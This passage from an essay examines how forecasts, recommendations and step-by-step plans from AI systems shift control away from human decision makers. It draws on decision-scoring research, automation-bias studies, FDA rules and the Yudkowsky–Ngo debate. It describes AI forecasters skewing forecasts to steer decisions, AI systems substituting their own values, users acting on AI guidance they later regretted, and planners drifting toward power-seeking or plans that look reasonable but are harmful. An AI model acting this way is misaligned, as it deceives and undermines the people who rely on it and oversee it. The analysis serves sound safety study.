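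0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

The lie nearly halves the penalty and cuts the chance of success from 80% to 10%. No one can detect the lie from the result, because the manager never tries A. The forecast that gets checked is accurate, so a forecaster who always lied this way would build an excellent record.

A forecaster can have an incentive to mislead a manager without having a hidden goal or caring whether the manager succeeds. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who must hire one of two software developers. The market gives the weaker developer a 60% chance of finishing on time and the stronger one 80%. An expert agrees with the 80% but thinks the weaker developer's chance is really 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires the stronger developer and the expert earns nothing, because that forecast needed no correction.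 By pushing the market's forecast for the stronger developer below 70%, the expert can get the weaker one hired and collect a reward for improving the weaker one's forecast. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* identifies two conditions that this incentive requires: some forecasts go unscored, and the forecasts affect which ones.

In the dam example, the squared penalty happens to favour the safer action, as the plain prediction did. But when the better action has the less predictable result, the penalty favours the worse one.

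Chen and colleagues proved that a market can reward honest forecasts for every action only if the decision maker has some chance of taking every action, including those that look worse. If she will certainly not take an action, no reward can depend on whether the forecast for it was right. Their simplest method divides each score by the probability of the action she took. Suppose the manager takes the better-looking action nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. The penalty on the rare choice is then multiplied by ten, which exactly offsets its rarity, so the expected total penalty is the sum of the expected squared errors for the two actions, whichever looks better. Honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, while reporting 0.05 for A raises it to about 0.81.

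To do this, the manager must sometimes take the worse action on purpose, which lowers the overall chance of success from 80% to 73%. If the manager does so only once in a thousand times, the average chance of success barely falls, but the score on that one occasion is multiplied by a thousand. Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of taking the worse action shrinks. A dam operator would also have to explain to the people in the valley why she left the gate shut when she believed the risk was 30%.

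Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, considered a decision maker who won't randomise and always follows the advice. Their expert recommends one action and forecasts its result. They show that a scoring rule which never rewards a bad recommendation amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the outcome. One simple rule pays

my − m²/2,

where m is the value that the expert forecasts for the recommended action and y is the value that the decision maker actually gets. In effect, the expert buys m shares for a total price of m²/2. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an expert who recommends A and honestly forecasts 0.8 can expect 0.32. Recommending B with an honest forecast of 0.1 brings only 0.005.

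This rule can elicit the expected value of the recommended action, but little else. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no such rule can also strictly reward honesty about, say, how widely the results might vary, because the expert would then favour actions with predictable results. Shares create a further problem if the expert is an AI, because they give it a stake in what happens, which the designers of oracles hoped to avoid. It would gain from anything that raised the measured value, including methods the operator would never have approved.

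*Joint Scoring Rules* has two or more predictors compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. Steering the manager towards an easily predicted action would lower every predictor's penalty equally, so none would gain an advantage. The manager gets honest forecasts for each action and can still always take the best one. The paper proves that only this kind of zero-sum competition achieves both. It supports the result with an experiment in a toy environment that encouraged models to influence outcomes, and models trained this way did not learn to do so. The competition does not correct mistakes that all the predictors share.

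A forecaster may also care directly about the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for such cases. The payments have to offset whatever the forecaster gains or loses from the decision, so whoever sets them needs a fair idea of what the forecaster wants, which may be uncertain when the forecaster is an AI.

Scoring something that the decision can't change sometimes avoids the problem. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that compares advice with an external outcome, whether or not anybody follows the advice. For instance, the operator's gate doesn't affect the rain, so she could score the AI on its rainfall forecasts and use a river model to work out the flood risk for each gate position. She would then have to trust the river model.

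### Training without feedback from consequences

Bengio and colleagues try to keep the incentive from arising while the AI is being built. Their proposed AI, the Predictor, learns from a fixed set of past records to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining those records with a set of starting assumptions. Training may not reward or penalise the Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers, and developers may not choose between saved versions of the model based on those consequences.

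The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of an answer, including one of its own. It treats releasing the answer as an intervention, like opening a gate, and estimates what would follow. If the developers later observe the actual consequences, they can add them to the records for a new training run, but those observations don't affect the current run.

In the example with actions A and B, the Predictor would gain nothing by reporting 0.05 for A. If the records support 0.8, any other number is further from its training target, whichever action the manager takes. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the records. They may mislead, as the dam's did, if earlier managers chose A mainly in the hardest cases. And if a poor forecast leads managers to stop choosing A, later records will contain little to correct it.

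Bengio and colleagues make several assumptions. The records must reveal more about the true causes of events as they grow, and they must not have been selected to produce a particular effect. The same causal laws must hold in the future as in the past. The system must be able to express a correct causal model. The training data must separate facts from claims, so that "someone said the dam is safe" does not count as evidence in the same way as a measurement. The paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but offers no finished algorithm. The Predictor would not start from a pre-trained language model, so current chatbots are not examples of it.

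The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would make a specified harm substantially more likely even behind a safety filter called the Guardrail. This chance is at most

C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping all possible Predictors by how far they are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The theorem establishes that the chance is at most R times C. As an illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that R and C are small, because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, few Predictors would give such answers by accident, and the training contains no signal that would lead towards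 those few.

Bengio and colleagues also have a formal condition that is meant to capture training without feedback from consequences, but they leave its exact relation to the informal rule for later work. They do not show that the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact, that a Predictor's stated reasons reveal everything that affects its answers, or that the records contain enough information to recognise every hazard.

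The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. If the dam's records contain few storms like tonight's, the Predictor might put the risk with the gate shut at 3% when it is really 30%, and that one mistake would leave the operator with little reason to open the gate.

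## Recommendations: being told what to do

An AI that recommends an action has to judge what matters as well as what will happen. Suppose a dam operator asks whether to open a gate to reduce the risk of a flood that would do 100 units of damage. Opening it cuts the risk from 30% to 5%, which prevents an expected 0.25 × 100 = 25 units of damage, but it also wastes stored water. If the lost water is worth 20 units, the AI should recommend opening the gate. If it is worth 30, the AI should recommend keeping it shut. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the value of the water makes the decision.

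Suppose the operator values the water at 30 and the AI values it at 20, so it recommends opening the gate. If she follows the advice, her expected loss by her own values is 5 + 30 = 35 units, compared with 30 if she keeps the gate shut. The AI hasn't lied or misjudged the storm, so she would find nothing wrong if she checked its forecasts.

The operator also can't tell from the answer "open" how close the decision was, because the AI would give it whether the water was worth 24 units or nothing. She can find out more by asking how valuable the water would have to be for the advice to change. The answer is 25, which she can compare with her own estimate. It is harder for her to tell whose losses count. A flood hurts people in the valley, while wasted water may hurt farmers who need it in summer, and the single figure for the water determines how much weight each group gets. Adding up expected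 losses also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 units as exactly as bad as a certain loss of one, and the people below the dam may disagree.

The philosophy paper *Owning Decisions* concludes that using AI only to describe the situation helps people keep these judgements for themselves, but that descriptions are not free of values either. A flood alarm, for example, only reports that the risk is high, but whoever chose its threshold has already weighed the water against the flood. Suppose opening the gate always removes five-sixths of the risk, as it does tonight. Opening it is then worthwhile at any risk above 24% if the water is worth 20, and above 36% if the water is worth 30. Tonight's risk is 30%, so an alarm set at 24% will sound and one set at 36% will not.

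### From a list of options to a veto

Recommendations differ in how much they leave a person to do. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, ranked ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1 and ignores the person at level 10. Levels 2 to 6 cover the kinds of recommendation.

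| Level | What the AI does at the dam | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Full list of options | Lists all eight schedules | The gate stays shut |
| 3. Shortlist | Lists two or three schedules | The gate stays shut |
| 4. One suggestion | Advises her to open the gate tonight | The gate stays shut |
| 5. Action if approved | Opens the gate once she presses a button | The gate stays shut |
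| 6. Action unless vetoed | Opens the gate in ten minutes unless she stops it | The gate opens |

From level 2 to level 4, the AI narrows down the options. Above level 4, the options stay the same, but following the advice takes less effort. At level 4 the operator has to open the gate herself, at level 5 she only has to press a button, and at level 6 she has to make an effort only if she wants to reject the advice.

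The difference between approval and veto matters most when nobody is paying attention. Suppose the operator makes up her own mind on eight nights out of ten, whatever the AI proposes, and is too busy to respond on the other two. If the AI needs her approval, the gate stays shut on those two nights and the AI's proposal makes no difference. If it can act unless she vetoes the proposal, the proposal determines whether the risk on those nights is 5% or 30%. Averaged over all ten nights, the proposal can change the flood risk by 0.2 × 25 = 5 percentage points. If the AI's advice is good, the veto system is also safer here, because the gate opens even when she is busy.

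The scale ranks these arrangements but doesn't quantify the person's share of the decision. An operator who approves every proposal without reading it delegates as much at level 5 as she would at level 6. If she always takes the first schedule on a shortlist, she delegates nearly as much at level 3.

### Whether the wording changes what people do

Long before language models existed, psychologists studied the step from describing a situation to recommending an action. In their terms, the degree of automation rises when a machine does more of a task or takes over a later stage of it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* gives the example of an alarm that identifies a particular critical situation, which has a lower degree of automation than one that also advises the operator how to respond.

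*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) pooled 18 experiments. With more automation, people did better at routine work and found it less demanding, as long as the automation worked. But they were less aware of what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, which is roughly the step from a forecast to a recommendation.

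It is not clear how well this applies to a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in complex systems. They think such systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the wording directly. In an online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men having a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American and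 whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group had no AI advice, and the others saw advice from a language model, either an unbiased one or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag on the call for risk of violence, or no flag if the model would have suggested medical help. Participants already knew that a risk of violence was the reason to call the police, so the flag and the instruction gave them nearly the same information.

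Participants without AI advice showed no bias. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high. With biased flags, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant difference.

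The researchers also measured how strongly participants followed the model's suggestions to call the police. A biased instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of calling by 2.82 and non-experts' odds by 3.82. For someone who would otherwise have a 30% chance of calling, multiplying the odds by 2.82 would raise that chance to about 55%. The equivalent flags multiplied clinicians' odds by 0.87 and non-experts' by 0.99, neither of which is distinguishable from no effect.

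The evidence that wording changes whether clinicians follow advice is stronger than the evidence that flags remove the bias. For clinicians following biased advice, the 95% intervals for instructions (1.81 to 4.40) and flags (0.57 to 1.33) do not overlap. But the intervals for how differently clinicians treated African-American and white men overlap considerably, at 1.06 to 2.25 with biased instructions and 0.76 to 1.65 with biased flags.

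Flags also seemed to weaken good advice. When the model was unbiased, an instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would call by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. A designer who replaces recommendations with descriptions should therefore expect people to ignore some correct advice along with the mistakes.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

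*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included practice in critically evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference material. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the AI, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

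Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. These gaps are averages over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases they appeared in, the gap for the leading diagnosis in those cases was about 37 points.

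These figures come close to measuring delegated control, because they compare what happens after two different answers. They suggest the control was far from total, since the physicians still seem to have reached the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases with wrong advice. However, the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

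ChatGPT was mainly suggesting what was wrong with the patient, which is a question of fact, so the physicians were deferring to something closer to a description than to an instruction about treatment. Adam and colleagues found that a bare flag had little influence, but a detailed and plausible diagnosis may have much more.

### Advice that people regretted

Experiments can't show how often people follow an AI's advice in their own lives and wish they hadn't. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations. In a validation test, more than 95% of the models' severity ratings were within one level of a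 human's on a four-level scale.

The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or hand the AI actions that ought to reflect the user's values. Severe forms of each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe forms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about software development. This fits the idea that recommendations are riskiest where the answer depends on what the user cares about.

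The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, that a user had acted on the AI's guidance against the user's own values. In one cluster of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, making comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

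The rate is low, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the scale Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, it would still come to 18,000 conversations a day. They regard their figure as a lower bound, because people who regret taking advice may never come back to tell the AI. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't count the people who followed the advice and were happy with the result, and the figure therefore doesn't measure the share of advice that people regret.

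They found no cases in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own. Their method was unlikely to find many, since it relied on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. An operator who gradually came to value water as her AI does would see no harm to mention.

Users seem to like being told what to do, at least at first. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average. But the share was far below average when there were signs that the user had already acted against their own values. Training an AI on immediate ratings might therefore make it more directive than users would want in hindsight.

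The researchers tested one such risk with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. On 360 artificial prompts, picking the highest-scoring replies did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

### Options and instructions in US medical law

In the United States, the difference between offering options and giving an instruction helps determine whether medical software needs approval. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

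1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interpreted the third condition strictly in its 2022 guidance. A list of treatments qualified, but a single specific output did not. NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* reports the agency's reasoning that giving only one answer may cause automation bias.

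A list gives less protection than this suggests. Even a ranked list of treatments can qualify under the rule, and a doctor who always takes the first item delegates as much as one who follows a single recommendation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that the rule made developers build artificial choices into their software when clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment.

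FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January 2026. Software that gives a single specific output still fails the third condition. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the rules for medical devices. The software is still legally a device, but its developer can sell it without FDA review. According to the National Law Review, the agency had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them.

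The revision leaves developers to judge when only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency didn't explain how they should decide this. The medical facts may settle it in some cases. But one of the agency's own examples is software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. The right choice can depend on how a patient weighs years of pain against the risks of an operation, just as the right gate position depends on the value of the water.

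The agency is stricter about urgent decisions. It won't enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from information such as weight, smoking history and blood pressure. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the rules apply. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their presentation for the agency, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the urgent version fails the fourth condition. Software that raises an alarm when a patient's records suggest a stroke or sepsis fails it too.

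The resulting ranking differs from the usual one. Software that recommends a specific antibiotic can be exempt from the device rules, but software that only predicts that a patient will have a heart attack tonight cannot. The agency also counts the longer-term risk estimate as a single recommendation, much as the EU's Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It would place each function on two scales, one for how independently the function acts and one for how serious an error would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first scale as running from "non-directive" information, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The FDA asked for comments on the paper, which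 doesn't change any policy.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the two scales in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but objected that the line between non-directive and action-directing information is not obvious. It agreed with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. It asked for clear criteria and worked examples, and warned that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around them. It also wanted the agency to consider the whole path from output to treatment. A tool that gives a patient something to discuss at the next appointment leaves time for a doctor to step in, while one that recommends an immediate change of medication may not.

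### Whether clinicians can check the reasons

The fourth condition assumes that clinicians remain in charge of a decision if they can see the reasons for a recommendation. The agency recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing patient information.

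This works best when the reasons come from a source the clinician already knows. In one of the agency's examples, software suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease by matching the patient's records to a practice guideline, and shows which criteria the patient meets. A kidney specialist can check the match and notice if the guideline's priorities differ from the patient's. A language model's explanation is harder to use this way, because it may sound convincing without describing what produced the recommendation.

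The evidence suggests that clinicians don't reliably catch an AI's mistakes. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations did not solve the problem and sometimes made people worse at spotting an AI's errors. In the Pakistani trial, the wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, other sources to consult and recent training in how to question AI. Clinicians did ignore the biased flags in the hotline experiment, but the biased model suggested calling the police more often than the unbiased one. They may have noticed that it did so too often without checking its reasons in each case.

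The agency accepts that clinicians can't always check a recommendation, which is why urgent software fails the fourth condition. Its revision moved the discussion of automation bias from the third condition to the fourth, although Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the agency removed it. The agency argues there that the bias gets worse in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency supports this concern with a single paper from 2004. The Pakistani trial is much newer evidence that doctors rely too much on AI, but it gave everyone the same amount of time, so it can't show whether urgency makes the problem worse.

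*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they say the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, and they are talking about devices the FDA regulates. But if they are right, a clinician's own review is a weak substitute when software is exempt from FDA review.

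## Step-by-step plans: handing over the search for a method

A plan settles several choices where a recommendation settles one, and whether one step is sensible often depends on the others. Suppose a dam operator asks an AI what to do with the gate over the next three nights, and it tells her to open it tonight, shut it tomorrow and open it again on the third night. Judged alone, the second step looks reckless, because the storm will be at its worst tomorrow. The plan shuts the gate then because a tributary that joins the river below the dam will also peak tomorrow, so releasing water would worsen flooding in the valley. Opening the gate tonight makes room in the reservoir for tomorrow's rain.

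If she opens the gate on the third night in any case, the flood risk depends on the first two nights like this:

| | Shut tomorrow | Open tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Open tonight | 5% | 12% |
| Shut tonight | 30% | 18% |

Shutting the gate tomorrow lowers the risk from 12% to 5% if she follows the first step, but raises it from 18% to 30% if she skips that step to save water. She therefore can't judge the second step by itself, and removing only the first step from a good plan would leave her with the worst option in the table.

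She could still ask about all eight gate schedules, but a longer plan has far too many versions to ask about each one, and the AI has shown her only one. If she dislikes a step, she can't tell how removing it would affect the rest, so she has to ask for a new plan, and the AI searches again.

A plan can also set the order of tasks. For example, the operator has to warn the campers downstream before she opens the gate. Ten tasks can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so choosing one order takes almost 22 bits, compared with three bits for the gate schedule.

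The biggest choice is usually the method. The three-night schedule is based on using the gate. If she instead asks how to keep the valley dry, the AI might suggest sandbags, a call to the dam upstream, or cutting a levee so that the river floods somebody else's fields. These options can't be counted because nobody has listed them. In effect, the AI chooses which options to consider and shows her only one.

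### Approving one step at a time

The operator can take back some control by approving the plan in stages. If she agrees only to tonight's step and asks again tomorrow, tonight's answer settles one choice instead of three. She will also know by then how much rain has fallen.

However, each step she approves can make the next one harder to refuse. Suppose the plan is to replace the gate, and the first step is to take out the old one. She can still refuse the second step, but that would leave a hole in the dam. Approval in stages gives her real control only if she can stop after each stage and be in a tolerable position.

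The user also has to notice when something is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card bill. An AI based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some approved or corrected each action, some did both, and the rest only watched.

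Three of the six plans had flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one to produce the right result. Some of this trust was reasonable, since the AI completed one of the flawed plans correctly 78% of the time without any help. But another flawed plan never worked unless somebody edited it. It put two currency trades into one step, and the AI missed one of them because it could take only one action per step, a rule the participants' tutorial had explained. A reader who checked the plan against the request would have found nothing missing, since both trades were there.

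Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also edited the three faultless plans and made them worse on average. Approving each action clearly helped with only one task, a trip to Japan, where the AI tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people with an unedited plan, approval raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so we can't learn much from these results about the plans that current AI systems write, but people's ability to spot a flaw in a plausible plan has probably changed much less.

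### Why a plan might be dangerous even if the planner never acts

In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated whether an AI that only writes plans would be much safer than one that carries them out. Raymond Arnold's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* tries to explain Yudkowsky's side by paraphrasing a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

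Wentworth asks Arnold to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer. Most don't work, and most of those that do involve acquiring resources, because power helps with almost any hard task. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, which are so complicated that a plan is unlikely to respect them all by chance. An oracle that honestly looks for a plan likely to work will therefore probably find a harmful one. This is true even if the oracle has no goals of its own, because plans that are both effective and acceptable are hard to find.

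Yudkowsky made a similar point with an imaginary time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to a given result. The machine has no mind, but following its instructions would be as dangerous as following those of a scheming AI. Ngo thought there was still a difference between an AI that plans for a hypothetical situation and one that pursues goals in its real situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the first kind might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that somebody could present the real situation to it as the hypothetical one.

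Arnold doubts that people could reliably spot and reject bad plans by reading them, and thinks they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. How well inspection works depends heavily on how rare good plans are. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good plan and catches 99% of the bad ones. If half of all workable plans are good, 99% of the plans she accepts will be good. If only one in a thousand is good, only about 9% of the plans she accepts will be.

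Wentworth thinks that many people picture something like the first case, but that the second is closer to the truth for hard aims. The argument relies on counting plans, but an AI doesn't pick from the list at random. An AI trained on human writing will tend to start with the sorts of plans people write, most of which don't involve seizing power. This should help most with familiar tasks and less with aims that nobody has achieved, since those have no successful human plans to imitate. Developers could also train the AI to offer only reasonable-looking plans, but Arnold isn't sure whether this would make the problem better or worse, because the AI might learn to write harmful plans that look reasonable.

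### Where the argument starts to apply

Ngo replied in the comments below the dialogue, suggesting that curing cancer be replaced with other aims, such as winning a chess game against a grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time. It clearly fails for chess, where computers have beaten grandmasters for decades without trying to acquire anything, and Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He granted that it holds for taking over the galaxy. He asked what about curing cancer puts it among the dangerous aims.

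One reader suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it, while running a company requires dealing with the world all the time. Ngo thought this made sense but that it didn't explain why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another reader admitted nobody knows the threshold, but argued that an AI able to outwit business competitors is not far from realising that it could outwit people in general.

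Others replied that a powerful enough AI would be dangerous even at chess. In one reader's example, the AI tells its user to ask the opposing grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that somebody knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo accepted that a very powerful AI could behave like this, but he was asking about the first AI able to do a given task well, which might be much less capable of scheming. Evolution shaped people to compete for power far more than to do mathematics, so he expects an AI could surpass them at intellectual work while being much worse at taking over the world. Yudkowsky thinks the two abilities have more in common than they seem to, and that training an AI hard enough on one would tend to produce the other.

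The operator can move a long way along Ngo's list by changing her question. None of the eight gate schedules involves acquiring resources, so Wentworth's argument doesn't apply to them. If she instead asks how to keep the valley dry for the next fifty years, a workable plan may well involve acquiring money, land and political influence.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

One of Ngo's examples has since happened. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At three minutes a page, reading one would take over six working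 years. Alpöge instead published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

The proof fits Ngo's guess that an AI could do this task without the disaster that the argument predicts for harder ones. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky had already allowed in 2021 that an AI might prove a famous open conjecture without becoming dangerous, if it relied on a vast number of shallow patterns and a lot of searching. Because Claude is a general-purpose model, its proof is somewhat better evidence for Ngo than one from a specialised theorem prover would have been. But the same generality can also be read as a bad sign. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI.

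Alpöge also took part in the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided it from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore can't show what an AI would have done if given only the goal.

The most useful lesson for plans is how people checked the answer. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, and experts had vetted it before the proof existed. The code compiled without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Finally, several separate programs checked an inert copy of the proof, so that any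 malicious code in the original could not interfere, and found every step valid.

People could accept the proof without understanding it or trusting Claude, because mathematicians had written down exactly what counted as success before they saw the answer. Yudkowsky and Ngo had discussed in 2021 how a computer can check a proof, whereas people have to judge most scientific work. The operator has no formal statement of what she wants for the valley. If she wrote "no flooding" and a machine checked a plan against it, the plan to cut the levee and put the neighbour's fields under water might pass.

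### Specific, checkable and reversible plans

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2012 that people who ask an oracle for plans should prefer plans that are specific, checkable and reversible. Each of these properties helps, but they don't always work together.

An operator can check a specific plan like "Open the gate by 40 centimetres from nine until four" more easily than a vague one like "manage the water level proactively", which can hardly turn out to be wrong. But she also decides less when she follows the specific plan, because it sets the gate opening and the hours. In the 2021 discussion, Ngo suggested asking an AI for only a short, high-level plan, which would leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that if a short plan is hard enough to find that people need an AI to find it, the search behind it is still dangerous.

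Whether a person can catch a flaw in a plan depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose a plan for the dam's maintenance week lends the emergency pump to a neighbouring dam on Monday, takes the backup generator apart on Tuesday, and fills the reservoir for the farmers on Wednesday. Each step is routine. But if the power fails on Wednesday night, the reservoir will be full and the operator will have no generator to move the gate and no pump to use instead. She could find this flaw by listing the equipment she would have at the end of each day, but not by asking whether each step is reasonable on its own.

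She can find a missing task by comparing the plan with her original request. An experienced engineer may notice that the plan allows only an afternoon for a two-day job. But neither can find a flaw that depends on something the plan doesn't mention, such as a landslip that has narrowed the river below the dam. And if the method is new, they may have to try it to find out whether it works.

Reversibility limits the damage from flaws that nobody finds. Even if nine steps out of ten can be undone, the tenth may be the one that does the damage. The order of the steps also matters, because an operator who can leave the irreversible step until last can still back out after seeing how the others went. At a dam, she often can't wait, because keeping the gate shut to avoid an irreversible release of water could cause a flood, which she can't undo either.

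### When researchers carried out an AI's plans

The best test of what readers miss is in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, for which Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out plans for projects on new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random plan on one of them. An AI based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the plans and human experts had written 19, but the researchers didn't know which kind they had. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

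The rules allowed participants to change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI plan and 2.9 to each human one, mostly to sample sizes, datasets, measures of success and the models they tested. The clearest difference was that six of the AI plans called for people to judge the results, and participants replaced these people with automatic scoring to save time and money. They made no such change to any human plan. One AI plan had promised ratings from native speakers of several languages, which had excited the experts who first read it. The participant used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that it was hard to tell whether the method had helped. Si and colleagues dropped another plan from the study because it was so vague that the participant would have had to invent the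 method.

Before anyone carried out the plans, experts had scored them for expected effectiveness on a ten-point scale, giving the AI plans 6.0 and the human plans 4.8. After the work was done, the AI projects scored 4.1 and the human ones still scored 4.8. The difference in final scores could be due to chance, but the much larger drop for the AI plans is statistically clear, even without the six plans that had lost their human judges.

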